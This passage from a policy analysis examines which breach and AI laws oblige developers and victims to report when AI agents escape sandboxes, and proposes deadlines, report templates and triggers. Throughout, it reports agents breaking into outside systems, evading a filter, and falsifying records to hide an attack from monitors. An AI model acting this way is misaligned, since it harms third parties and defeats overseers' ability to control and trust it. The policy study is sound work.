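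| Law | Agent reads a stranger's personal data on an outside system | Agent enters an outside system that holds no personal data | Agent exposes its operator's own user data | Agent leaves the sandbox and touches nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California § 1798.82 | Victim, if the agent acquired data of a listed type | Nobody | Operator, if an outsider acquired data of a listed type | Nobody |
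| GDPR | Victim, unless risk is unlikely | Nobody | Operator, unless risk is unlikely | Nobody |
| NIS2 | Victim, if in a listed sector and the incident is significant | Victim, on the same conditions | Operator, on the same conditions | Probably nobody |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Victim, if public and the incident is material | Victim, on the same conditions | Operator, on the same conditions | Operator in theory, if public and the escape is material |
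| CIRCIA (proposed) | Victim, if covered and the incident is substantial | Victim, on the same conditions | Operator, on the same conditions | Nobody |

The operator does not appear in the first two columns, which describe an agent attacking an organisation that had nothing to do with the test. These are the events that have worried people most. The operator has duties in the third column because it holds the exposed data, just as it would if an employee had lost a laptop containing that data.

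In the California and GDPR rows, the victim or operator may only be storing or handling the data for another company. If so, it tells that company, which then has to notify the people affected or the regulator.

Fischer and Presta write that most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data. In those cases the two privacy laws do not apply, and whether the other three apply depends on what kind of organisation the agent entered. If it was a small, privately held software company outside the listed sectors, none of the five laws would require anyone to report the break-in.

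The last column is almost empty because these laws protect data, services and investors, and an agent that defeats a sandbox but is caught before it reaches anything has harmed none of them. Such an escape could still be the most informative event of the year for other developers. The SEC entry is there because an escape could jeopardise the operator's systems without damaging them, though a company would rarely judge a single harmless escape to be material.

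### What victims and lawyers said

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, at first asked OpenAI to voluntarily hand over records of what the agents had done and provide $100 million worth of computing power. Eight days later, according to Goryachev, Delangue was calling for mandatory disclosure of AI agent cyberattacks across the industry. The change is understandable, since under a voluntary arrangement the company had investigated for days without knowing whose agents it was facing.

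Modal was more concerned with limiting what the incident implied about its own security. According to Lowenstein Sandler, Modal said that the agents had used one customer's account and that its platform and isolation controls had held. A victim has reason to say this, because customers and regulators will ask about its defences even when the attacker has confessed.

Lowenstein Sandler's main concern is evidence. In both the OpenAI and the Anthropic cases, the party that caused the harm held the primary record of it, and examined that record only after something external prompted it to. This directly affects a victim's legal position, because the victim has to decide, without access to the best evidence, whether data left its systems.

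Hugging Face faced this difficulty in July, while it was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data. OpenAI's transcripts might have partly resolved that question, but no breach statute obliged OpenAI to search them on its victim's behalf.

The practices in the US agencies' October guidance are voluntary, as Townsend notes in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026), so the guidance has not filled the gap. In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), Parnes argues that these practices leave victims dangerously exposed. That criticism is fair as far as legal rights go, because a victim cannot force an operator to follow the guidance.

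### Notice by contract

Companies can write the missing duty into their contracts with each other. Kohel, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident*, recommends that customers require an AI supplier to tell them within, for example, 24 to 48 hours of detecting a containment failure, an unexpected escape onto a network or misuse of credentials. Kohel also advises agreeing in advance who pays for forensic work, repairs and breach notices if an agent disrupts another party's systems. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies check whether their agreements with model providers, evaluation firms and sandbox platforms require notice of incidents that begin in a supplier's environment and spread to their own.

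These clauses would be most useful between a developer and the outside firm that tests its models. Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood what the other had set up. A contract could have specified who would check the network, who would read the logs, and how soon each had to warn the other about anything unexpected. The same applies to Google and the outside lab testing Gemini.

A contractual duty to give notice that starts when the supplier "detects" a failure does not cover failures the supplier overlooks, so the clause should also require monitoring. A contract also normally gives rights only to its parties. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had no part in the tests, and they could not have negotiated a notice clause with a company they did not know was a threat to them. A developer and its evaluator could promise each other to warn any outsider their agents harm,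 but the outsider might be unable to enforce that promise unless the contract gave it the right to do so.

### How far the old laws can stretch

Courts could deal with most questions about AI agents and legal persons without new legislation. For example, they could fairly easily interpret "unauthorized person" to include the company behind an agent. But this would only confirm that a breach took place and that the victim therefore has to send the notices.

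These laws are much harder to use against the operator. In California, the best argument relies on the rule for businesses that hold data they do not own. If an agent copies a third party's customer records into its operator's logs, the operator now holds data it does not own. Read very literally, the rule might require the operator to tell the owner immediately that an unauthorised person has acquired the records.

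The order of events makes the statute hard to apply. It defines a breach as an acquisition that compromises information "maintained by the person or business", and the operator did not maintain this information until its agent had taken it. A court that wanted to protect the affected people might overlook this problem, but the operator would have the stronger argument.

The GDPR offers a slightly stronger route. An operator that keeps transcripts containing strangers' personal data, and decides to study them, is probably the controller of those copies. Article 14 generally requires a controller to inform people when it obtains their data from a source other than them. The operator might therefore have to contact the strangers, or at least explain why it could not. However, the article has an exception for disproportionate effort, and the GDPR might not apply to a test that an American company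 ran in America. A privacy notice would also be an indirect way to report a break-in, since it need not explain how an agent got out of its sandbox.

An operator covered by NIS2 or the SEC rule might have to report damage to its own systems. Regulators could encourage such reports by stating that it counts as an incident when an operator's own agent takes unauthorised control of the operator's computers. That would clear up an uncertainty, but the report would still cover the operator's losses and not the victim's.

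The remaining gaps need new law. Under any reasonable reading, these statutes do not require an operator to search its records for victims, warn an organisation that the operator's agent has entered its systems, or report an attack on a system that holds no personal data and belongs to an unregulated company. The AI laws put the duty on the right company, but their definitions are too narrow or uncertain to close these gaps reliably.

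A duty to warn the victim would be a fairly modest addition to existing law. California already requires a business that stores someone else's data to tell the owner as soon as it discovers a breach, because the business knows what happened and the owner knows whom to contact. Similarly, an operator may know which systems its agent entered and what the agent read, while the victim knows whose data was there and which laws apply. If the operator had to share what it knows, the victim's existing duties could start months earlier in cases like Anthropic's.

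Such a rule would have made little difference to the timing in July, when OpenAI notified Hugging Face within about a day of identifying its own agents. It would matter more in the Medicare portal case, where the operator knew for a month before telling the victim. It would not help when a company never reviews its logs, because the company would not know there was anything to report.

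## Whom to notify, by when and with what

When an AI agent breaks into another company's system, its developer and that company may both have to file reports, with deadlines from 24 hours to 30 days. The table assumes that each law applies. Days are calendar days unless marked otherwise.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Time allowed | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovery of the incident |
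| California SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developer, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours | Discovery of the danger |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Developer, to the Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
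| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Model provider, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to a national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Awareness of the serious incident |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatory, to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Awareness that its model was involved |
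| GDPR | Controller, to its regulator | 72 hours | Awareness of the breach |
| NIS2 | Covered organisation, to a national authority | 24 hours for a warning; 72 hours for a fuller notice; a final report one month later | Awareness of the significant incident |
| California § 1798.82 | Business, to affected residents | 30 days; if more than 500 residents, a copy to the Attorney General 15 days after telling them | Discovery of the breach, or notice of it |
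| SEC Item 1.05 | Public company, to investors | 4 business days | The company's finding that the incident is material |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Covered organisation, to CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; the payment |

Article 55 gives no number of days, so the Code's limits are the most definite guide to what the AI Office expects. The five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, which fits most agent break-ins best, appears only in the Code and does not bind a company that hasn't signed it, though *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, attributes both this limit and the two-day limit to the Act itself. The CIRCIA limits are provisional, but Tech Jack Solutions, a cybersecurity site, already advises companies to check that their response plans can meet them.

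### Every clock depends on what somebody knows

None of the clocks for reporting an incident starts when the agent acts. They start when somebody learns something, believes it or decides it.

The Code gives a company five days to report, counted from the day it becomes aware of its model's involvement, because it may not know of that involvement when the incident happens. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, but OpenAI did not link the attack to its agents until July 20, so its report was due on July 25. If the five days had run from the break-in, the report would have been due on July 16, before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

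However, a company that never checks its logs never triggers the reporting deadline. A short deadline doesn't fix this, and might even make a company less eager to check.

"Discovery" also leaves open who has to know. An OpenAI team saw warning signs in May, but the leaders of the July response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. A company could claim that it discovers an event only when somebody senior understands it. Counting from when the first employee saw the evidence is safer, because a regulator probably will too.

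A developer might also argue that California's 15 days, which run from the discovery of a "critical safety incident", start only once it has established every part of that definition. New York and Illinois give developers less time, but their standard of reasonable belief also starts the clock earlier. The earlier start could easily matter more than the shorter limit.

The SEC's rule gives a company the most control over when the clock starts, because the four business days begin when the company decides that the incident is material. The company must decide without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, so it can't postpone the decision indefinitely, but what counts as unreasonable is very open to dispute.

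US health privacy law partly solves this problem by treating a breach as discovered on the first day an organisation knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under a similar rule for AI developers, the reporting period would begin even if a company had the evidence in its logs but did not look. Regulators would have to decide how much searching is reasonable, which is hard when a developer has billions of agent runs.

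### Three cases, in days

Hoefer observes that the false tip to Philadelphia police involved at least three timelines. The next table shows separately how long an operator took to notice what its agent had done and how long it then took to tell the victim.

| Case | From the agent's action to the operator's discovery | From discovery to telling the victim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 52 to 91 days | 1 to 18 days | 62 to 100 days |
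| Australian Medicare statistics portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days |
| Google Gemini intrusions | Not public | Not public | Nearly two months until Google told the public |

The Philadelphia figures are ranges because the public account gives only approximate dates. Anthropic's model submitted the tip in July, the company detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. The ranges treat "late September" as September 21 to 30 and "early October" as October 1 to 9. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, so the true total is probably near the bottom of its range. A duty to report immediately on discovery would have shortened the delay by 18 days at most. At least 52 days had already passed before anyone at Anthropic knew, so the company would have shortened it much more by checking what its agents were submitting to real websites.

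Documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament give more exact dates for the Medicare breach. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was asked to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, early on June 19. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by August 12, after a review of past runs. The company emailed Services Australia on September 10.

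Some accounts put the total at 84 days, counting from the agent's break-in on June 18, US time, to the email's arrival on September 10, Australian time. Using Australian time for both dates gives 83 days.

A 72-hour limit running from August 12 would have required OpenAI to tell somebody by August 15, which was 26 days before the actual email. A 15-day limit would have required it by August 27, 14 days before the email. The choice between the two limits moves the deadline by only 12 days, and neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI wrote the incident down.

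Less is known about the Gemini case, in which Google's model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and disclosed the incident only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. We can't tell from that delay when the lab noticed, when it told Google, or when the three companies found out.

State law puts the reporting duty on the developer, but an outside lab running the test may well see the evidence first. If the lab does not tell the developer, the developer has not discovered the failure and its reporting period has not started. The testing contract can close this gap by requiring the lab to notify the developer, and a regulator could help by treating the lab's knowledge as the developer's.

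### The federal channel

The White House has demanded faster reports than any of these laws require. In October 2026 its new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose any incident involving their models and quickly repair the damage. Hoefer reports that a few days later, at its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Department of War's under secretary for research and engineering, to work out how AI companies should report breaches, hacks and similar events to the federal government.

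No federal statute clearly requires these reports, so "must" overstates the legal obligation. It is also unclear whether "immediately" means after the incident or after its detection. Anthropic could say it told Philadelphia police fairly promptly after detecting the false tip, while the police could reply that the notice came about two months late.

In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising four layers of controls and audits. Fischer and Presta treat the accord as a form of self-governance. Audits might uncover incidents that a company has missed, but agreeing to them does not commit the company to notify victims by a deadline.

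The most practical federal document is the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists the guidance's last three practices as coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. Hoefer adds that the guidance creates channels for sharing information about both incidents and near misses with the three agencies, so companies can report to them while Michael's process is being developed. The agencies note that some practices may not apply to minor incidents.

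NSA strongly encourages organisations to adopt these practices but does not require them to. An AI company that sells to the government may feel it has little choice, particularly as a senior official of the Department of War is designing the process. This commercial pressure will not affect a company without government contracts.

| Binding now | Binding later | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53; EU AI Act; GDPR; NIS2, through national laws; state breach laws; SEC rule | New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, from January 1, 2027; CIRCIA, once its rule takes effect | Task force's demand; White House accord; the agencies' ten practices; EU Code of Practice |

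The federal plans also leave unsettled who is responsible for what. In a November bulletin, NIST listed sharing information about incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among its areas for future work. Until someone assigns these responsibilities, a developer and an outside lab can each assume that the other will notify the victim.

### What to put in the report

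No operator can complete an investigation within a 72-hour deadline, and even METR's relatively narrow one took weeks. The solution is to report in stages, as signatories to the EU's Code already must. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, they file a first report within 2 to 15 days, send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that.

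The template below uses the Code's later stages but sets a one-day deadline for the first notice, because victims need it sooner than regulators do. The operator can send each recipient the same core facts, leaving out any that recipient doesn't need.

| Field | First notice, within a day | Update, within a week and then every four weeks | Final analysis, within 60 days of resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
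| Contact | A named person who answers the phone at any hour | Any change | Any change |
| Dates | When the operator's staff first saw evidence; best estimate of when the activity began and ended | Corrected times | Full timeline, including who at the operator knew what and when |
| Systems | Every affected system identified so far | Others found since | Full list, with the searches behind it |
| Data | What the agent read, copied or changed, as far as known | Results of the log review | Confirmed list, and what the logs cannot show |
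| Status | Stopped, still running or not yet verified | Evidence that it has stopped | How the operator checked |
| Advice to the victim | Urgent steps, such as replacing credentials | Revised steps | Lasting repairs |
| Model and safeguards | Model version, if known | Which safeguards were on or off | Where else the same model runs |
| Cause | Usually unknown | Provisional class of containment failure | Class, contributing human errors, root cause and severity ratings |
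| Next report | Date | Date | How the operator will send corrections |

A first notice can honestly leave a lot unknown, including when the activity began, how many organisations it affected, what the agent read and why it acted. Under the Code (Samwald and colleagues), signatories record in the report which of the required information they do not yet have. Similarly, under US government guidance on service outages, hosted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), providers should share what is known, unknown and under investigation, and avoid marketing language.

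An operator that reports a fact as "unknown" should say why, so the recipient knows how to respond. The recipient can expect an answer if the operator hasn't searched its logs yet, but should assume the worst and protect itself if the logs no longer exist. The operator shouldn't use "unknown" for facts it can establish itself, such as when its own staff first saw the activity or which other organisations it has contacted.

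A statement that there is "no evidence" needs the same care. OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. This was useful, and probably more honest than a flat denial, but a recipient would still want to know which records OpenAI had searched and whether they were complete.

State law requires much less. A report under California's SB 53 has to give only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a short, plain description, and say whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could comply in four sentences without naming the victim or the model, or saying whether the agent was still active.

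The developer also doesn't have to give the date it discovered the incident. California's 15-day deadline runs from that date, so the emergency office could be unable to tell whether a report was late.

Requiring so little is reasonable for a first notice, since a developer has little excuse for delaying a four-sentence report. But California requires nothing further. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to, so the state could be left with an account written when the developer knew least.

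### One invented incident, day by day

Alder and Larkfield are invented companies. Alder is a large American AI developer that has signed the Code. Larkfield is a cloud storage company, listed on a US stock exchange, with customers in California and Ireland. This example assumes that the laws apply to both.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Deadline this sets |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 1 | During a training run, an Alder agent leaves its sandbox, enters a Larkfield server and reads 2,000 customers' email addresses and passwords. | None |
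| Tuesday, April 20 | Alder reviews old logs and finds the intrusion. An engineer confirms that the server was real. | Alder's first report under the Code: April 25 |
| Wednesday, April 21, 2 p.m. | Alder phones Larkfield's security team and sends extracts from the logs. Larkfield confirms the breach at once. | Larkfield's NIS2 warning: April 22, 2 p.m. Its GDPR notice and fuller NIS2 notice: April 24, 2 p.m. Letters to Californians: May 21 |
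| Thursday, April 22 | Larkfield sends the NIS2 warning in the morning. | None |
| Friday, April 23 | Alder files its first report with the AI Office. | Alder's next update: May 21 |
| Saturday, April 24 | Larkfield files its GDPR notice and fuller NIS2 notice. | Larkfield's final NIS2 report: May 24 |
| Monday, April 26 | Larkfield decides that the breach is material. | Larkfield's filing for investors: April 30 |
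| Wednesday, April 28 | Alder finds that the agent falsified records to hide the attack from Alder's monitors. Its lawyers now believe that the event meets the state definition. | Alder's reports to New York and Illinois: May 1. To California: May 13 |
| Friday, May 14 | Larkfield writes to 900 affected Californians. | Copy to California's Attorney General: May 29 |
| Friday, May 28 | The two companies finish their repairs and close the incident. | Alder's final report under the Code: July 27 |

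No one faced a reporting deadline for the first 50 days after the break-in. Alder's discovery then triggered one deadline, and its phone call triggered four more for Larkfield. If CIRCIA were in force on the terms proposed in 2024, Larkfield would also have to report to CISA by April 24.

Alder's California deadline is open to argument. The company could count from April 28, when it learned about the false records, but the state might say that Alder discovered the incident on April 20, which would make the report due on May 5. Alder should file by May 5. It should also plan ahead for the deadlines of April 24, April 25 and May 1, which all fall on weekends.

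If Alder had waited 29 days to tell Larkfield, as OpenAI did with Services Australia, Larkfield would have heard on May 19 and could lawfully have written to its Californian customers as late as June 18. That is 109 days after the agent read their passwords, compared with 81 under the original timetable. Larkfield would have met every deadline, but its customers would have gone four more weeks without knowing to change their passwords. By comparison, halving the GDPR's 72-hour limit would have saved a day and a half.

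### Common errors

OpenAI made several mistakes in notifying Australia that other operators could easily repeat. The most serious was waiting to notify agencies until its investigation was complete. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company wanted to give agencies a detailed account once it had finished investigating. OpenAI has since apologised for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

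Delaying notice to a victim is justified only for the time needed to confirm that an agent entered a real system. A developer searching billions of runs will turn up many false alarms, and a victim that receives repeated mistaken warnings may ignore the next one. After confirmation, each extra week improves the operator's account of the incident but leaves the victim exposed.

OpenAI also emailed an inbox that Services Australia kept for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day and did not see the email for almost 36 hours. An operator should phone the victim's security team or, if it can't find a number, go through the national cybersecurity agency. It should keep trying until a person confirms receiving the notice.

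The wording of the email may have made matters worse. It referred to a "security vulnerability", the term an outside researcher would use for a weakness that somebody might exploit one day, but an agent had already exploited this one. The email would surely have moved through the agency faster if its subject line had stated that OpenAI's own agent had broken into a government system.

OpenAI offered to provide supporting evidence instead of attaching it. Services Australia's staff therefore had to confirm the weakness themselves, which took until September 15, and they did not contact OpenAI for details until September 22. A first notice should go through a secure channel and include enough evidence for the victim to find the intrusion in its own logs.

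The news took nine days from OpenAI's email to reach the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. OpenAI and the agency each caused part of the delay. Organisations that might receive such a notice need a plan for passing it on. The US guidance recommends control-incident drills that include reporting, and a drill would quickly show whether anyone monitors the inbox.

Operators also tend to treat one report as if it covered everyone. After filing with the AI Office, they still need to tell the victim which passwords to change, and phoning the victim doesn't meet California's reporting requirement. Publishing too early or too late can also cause problems. Information Age reports that Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, so the first notice should include any plans to publish. Google delayed its announcement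 until a newspaper called.

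## Where a law should set the trigger

A reporting deadline only matters if the law covers the event, and most of the containment failures of 2026 either fell outside the AI laws or were hard to classify under them. Anyone drafting a better rule has to decide which facts trigger a report. The five main candidates differ most in what an operator has to know before it can tell that it must report.

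| Trigger | What the operator must know on day one |
|---|---|
| Actual harm | What damage the agent did, and whether it reaches the legal threshold |
| Deception or intent by the agent | What the agent recognised, and whether it misled anybody |
| Any crossing of a set boundary | Which limits applied, and that the agent went beyond one |
| Effect on a third party | That the agent acted on somebody else's system, account or data |
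| Information that would change the authorities' view of risk | What the authorities already know and expect |

Operators can apply the boundary trigger most easily because they set the limits and hold the logs. The third-party trigger takes a little longer because somebody has to confirm that a server is real and find out who owns it. Harm is harder to judge because the victim often has the best evidence.

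Deception can take weeks to establish. OpenAI identified its agents on July 20, but METR's finding that some of them had falsified records came out 37 days later. A trigger based on deception is also least reliable for the models that are most skilled at deceiving.

Arnold and Llerena propose the last trigger, which would base reporting on which information is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. Their candidates are unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. A developer would have to report deception or loss of control, but also events that involve neither, such as the theft of a model, even if nobody was hurt.

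This test is the best account of what reports are for, but it would be a poor instruction to companies because they would have to guess what officials believe. A developer whose agents have escaped their sandboxes fifty times might sincerely find the next escape unsurprising, even if the regulator has never heard of one. It would be better for the regulator to apply the test itself and publish a list of reportable events. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have rulemaking power partly because some events will become less worth reporting once people understand them.

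### Six incidents under five triggers

The next table tests the triggers in hindsight. "Harm" here means injury, lost data or exposed private data, a far lower bar than in the state laws. A "boundary" includes limits so obvious that nobody wrote them down.

| Incident | Harm | Deception or intent | Boundary | Third party | View of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent gets online, May 26 | No | Unclear | Yes | None known | Yes |
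| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 enters a real company's database | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare statistics portal | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visa forms | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| PocketOS deletion | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, its customers | Unclear |
| **Caught / missed / unclear** | 3 / 3 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 4 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 1 / 0 | 4 / 0 / 2 |

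The deception trigger does badly mainly because four of its six answers are unclear, and a company that is unsure will usually decide it has nothing to report. The boundary trigger catches everything, but it would also catch thousands of trivial events.

The third-party trigger misses only the agent that got online on May 26. But that is the event a regulator would most have wanted to hear about, because it came more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

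A drafter could fix this by adding a narrow kind of boundary crossing to the third-party trigger. An operator would have to report when it reasonably believes that an agent it runs has done either of these things:

1. entered, used or changed somebody else's system, account or data without permission
2. left an environment that the operator meant to keep closed, or taken control of a system that limits or monitors it

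This wording would cover all six. The visa forms are the least clear case, because the State Department invites the public to file real applications but not fake ones. An operator could apply either test from its logs without first working out why the agent acted.

### Cause as a field in the report

A reasonable argument for exempting misconfigurations is that an open network connection is an ordinary engineering mistake, and a regulator may learn little about AI from it.

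If a law exempted misconfiguration, the company would decide whether an incident qualified at the point when it knew least about it. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in September it partly blamed the models. Under such a law, the July assessment would have exempted the incidents from reporting. Anthropic would also have had a legal reason not to run the replays that changed its mind, since they could only have made an exempt incident reportable.

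Nearly any containment failure can also be blamed on human error. OpenAI's repairs before the Hugging Face break-in were incomplete, and PocketOS's agent could reach both the live data and the backups. *AI*, a newsletter post on the year's incidents (Parekh, 2026), mentions another case, from August, in which a Meta model got out of a misconfigured sandbox and into another company's systems. An exemption for misconfiguration could easily cover most of the cases that made people want a law.

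An exemption for prompt injection would cause a similar problem. The US agencies sensibly exclude actions directed by an attacker from their definition of a control incident. But if a law exempted those actions from reporting, an operator could delay its report while it searched for hidden commands.

It is better to make cause a field in the report than a condition for reporting. The operator can enter "unknown" on the first day and correct it later, and the regulator can still separate network faults from cases where an agent got past a working barrier. Some reports will be routine, but an open connection that no agent used would not need to be reported.

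Intent can matter later, for liability or prosecution. Fischer and Presta point out that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that an attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to apply when an AI system acts by itself. A prosecutor can spend months on that question, which is too long for a victim who needs the first notice within days.

### How many reports?

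*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from September 26, gives the best public indication of how common these events are. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of recent episodes in which models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The episodes included sandbox escapes, hijacked websites and attempts to get around monitors. Some attempts failed, and most of the episodes were not known to have caused real-world harm.

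The figure comes from unnamed sources and includes some tests in which companies were trying to make models misbehave, but it is enough for a rough estimate. Suppose there were 30,000 episodes in six months, all of them boundary crossings, and 1% affected a third party. Suppose also that an official needs one hour to read a report of an ordinary crossing and eight hours to read one involving a third party.

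| | Any boundary crossing | Effect on a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per year | 60,000 | 600 |
| Reports per day | 164 | Fewer than 2 |
| Hours of review per year | 64,200 | 4,800 |
| Full-time reviewers, at 1,600 hours a year each | 40 | 3 |

The 1% is the weakest assumption, because nobody has published the real share. A share of 0.1% would mean 60 third-party reports a year, and 10% would mean 6,000. The combined trigger would also cover agents that leave a closed environment. If those cases made up another 2% of episodes on top of the assumed 1%, the total would be 1,800 reports a year, or about five a day.

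A national regulator could hire forty reviewers, though a small state office could not. The greater danger is that the 600 reports that matter would be hard to find among the other 59,400.

These totals will grow with the amount of testing. Mills reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an adversarial test whose tasks it could solve only by escaping. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would take about 670,000 runs, and Mills's sources say companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. The rate should be much lower in ordinary work. A rule can reduce the count further by exempting behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, as long as nothing left the test.

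The law also has to define what counts as one incident. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which could require one report or 700. The same question arises in a case Parekh describes, in which OpenAI's agents sent more than 16,000 requests to a United Nations trade data site between April and June and got around a filter meant to block them. A sensible rule would require one report for all events that share a cause and a target. The report would give the number of agents and actions.

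### Tiers, summaries and counts

Legislators can deal with the volume of reports by requiring more detail about serious events and less about minor ones. Arnold and Llerena would keep the narrow categories in today's laws for the more burdensome disclosures and use short reports for a wider range of events. If a full report would get in the way of stopping an incident, the company could send a simple notice first.

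The weakness of severity tiers is that companies would rate their own incidents. Even on a fairly simple barrier scale, a coder can rate the September 20 escape a 2 or a 3, depending on how many organisations the coder thinks were at risk. Tiers are harder to manipulate if they depend on facts: whether the agent reached an outsider, whether it is still running, and whether staff had to stop it by hand.

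Periodic summaries take less work than individual reports. According to Arnold and Llerena, evaluation organisations such as METR have argued that periodic reporting saves time and removes a reason to rush assessments before a model's release. Arnold and Llerena think that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face break-in, may not need a rapid report to the authorities.

That may be right for a break-in that is over and already known to its victim, but it's wrong for a warning sign. A quarterly summary covering May 26 would have run to June 30, and the agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, so the summary would have arrived too late unless it was due within ten days of the quarter's end. A 15-day report, counted from the day of the event, would have been due on June 10, a month before the break-in, but it would have helped only if an official had read it and asked OpenAI what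 the company was doing about its sandboxes.

Aggregate counts are the easiest to report and suit the many minor crossings, but a count means little without the total number of runs. Five hundred escapes in a million runs is a rate of 0.05%, while the same number in 10,000 runs is 5%. A company that searches its logs carefully will also find more escapes than one that barely looks, so the count should come with the number of runs the company reviewed. Arnold and Llerena would let companies anonymise and aggregate reports so that nobody suffers for uncovering problems, but a regulator could not then follow up with a company whose numbers were getting worse.

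A law could reasonably require individual reports for the two events in the combined trigger, a quarterly list of serious near misses, and counts of everything else.

### Near misses

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It notes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent researchers, AI companies' own disclosures, the companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. Because several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, GovAI concludes that those laws have important gaps.

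The best argument for including near misses comes from Arnold and Llerena, who observe that if companies have to report only massive damage or loss of life, governments will already know about most of what they receive. Near-miss reports could also be reassuring. Hoefer suggests that a large enough collection would show which events look alarming in a test but rarely progress toward harm.

One objection to requiring reports of near misses is that there could be too many. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that near misses are 300 times as common as harmful events. It also cites hospital studies in which 82% of safety events caused no injury, 18% caused minor injury and fewer than 1% caused serious injury. That is only about four harmless events for each harmful one. If AI agents caused 50 harmful incidents a year, the first ratio would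 imply 15,000 near misses and the second about 200. Much of that difference probably comes from what people count as a near miss, so the law's definition could affect the number of reports more than the agents' behaviour does.

The trigger is hard to word. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned in June that, four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, the law still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. A near miss is harder to define than an incident, because somebody has to judge what could have happened.

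A duty to report near misses is also hard to enforce. A near miss usually leaves no victim to complain, so a company that stays silent will probably not be caught, and companies that report honestly will look worse than rivals that don't.

The alternative is to let companies share near misses voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, describes how a developer might informally brief an agency on a new capability or on early findings from its own adversarial tests. People may well be franker in a briefing than in a legal filing. But this depends on companies choosing to speak, and OpenAI did not make its May sightings public until late August.

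The arguments against a general duty to report near misses are strong, but they apply much less to a few specific kinds that an engineer can recognise. These should include an agent leaving a closed environment without doing damage, an agent switching off a monitor, and staff finding a working route out of a sandbox before any agent uses it. The first two should be reported individually, while the third can wait for the quarterly list. Vaguer near misses are better left to voluntary channels.

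### Training, testing and internal use

Before 2026 it was easier to argue that a reporting law should start when a model is released. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposed a legally mandated system for handling incidents after deployment. It classed frontier AI development as a "security-critical" sector, alongside civilian nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous biology. A release-based rule also protects trade secrets and leaves researchers free to run tests in which models are meant to misbehave.

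The events of 2026 have badly weakened that position. A rule limited to released models would have missed most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena expect such cases to recur, because developers are usually the first to use their most capable models and may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. They also expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as companies use AI to speed up their research.

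In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in regulation, along with controls on internal deployment, training and containment.

Confidentiality justifies limiting who sees a report about an unreleased model, but not skipping the report. Researchers have a better case for an exemption, because they need to provoke bad behaviour. That exemption should end when the behaviour reaches systems outside the test, since an attack does a company the same harm even if it began as research.

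### Deployers and open models

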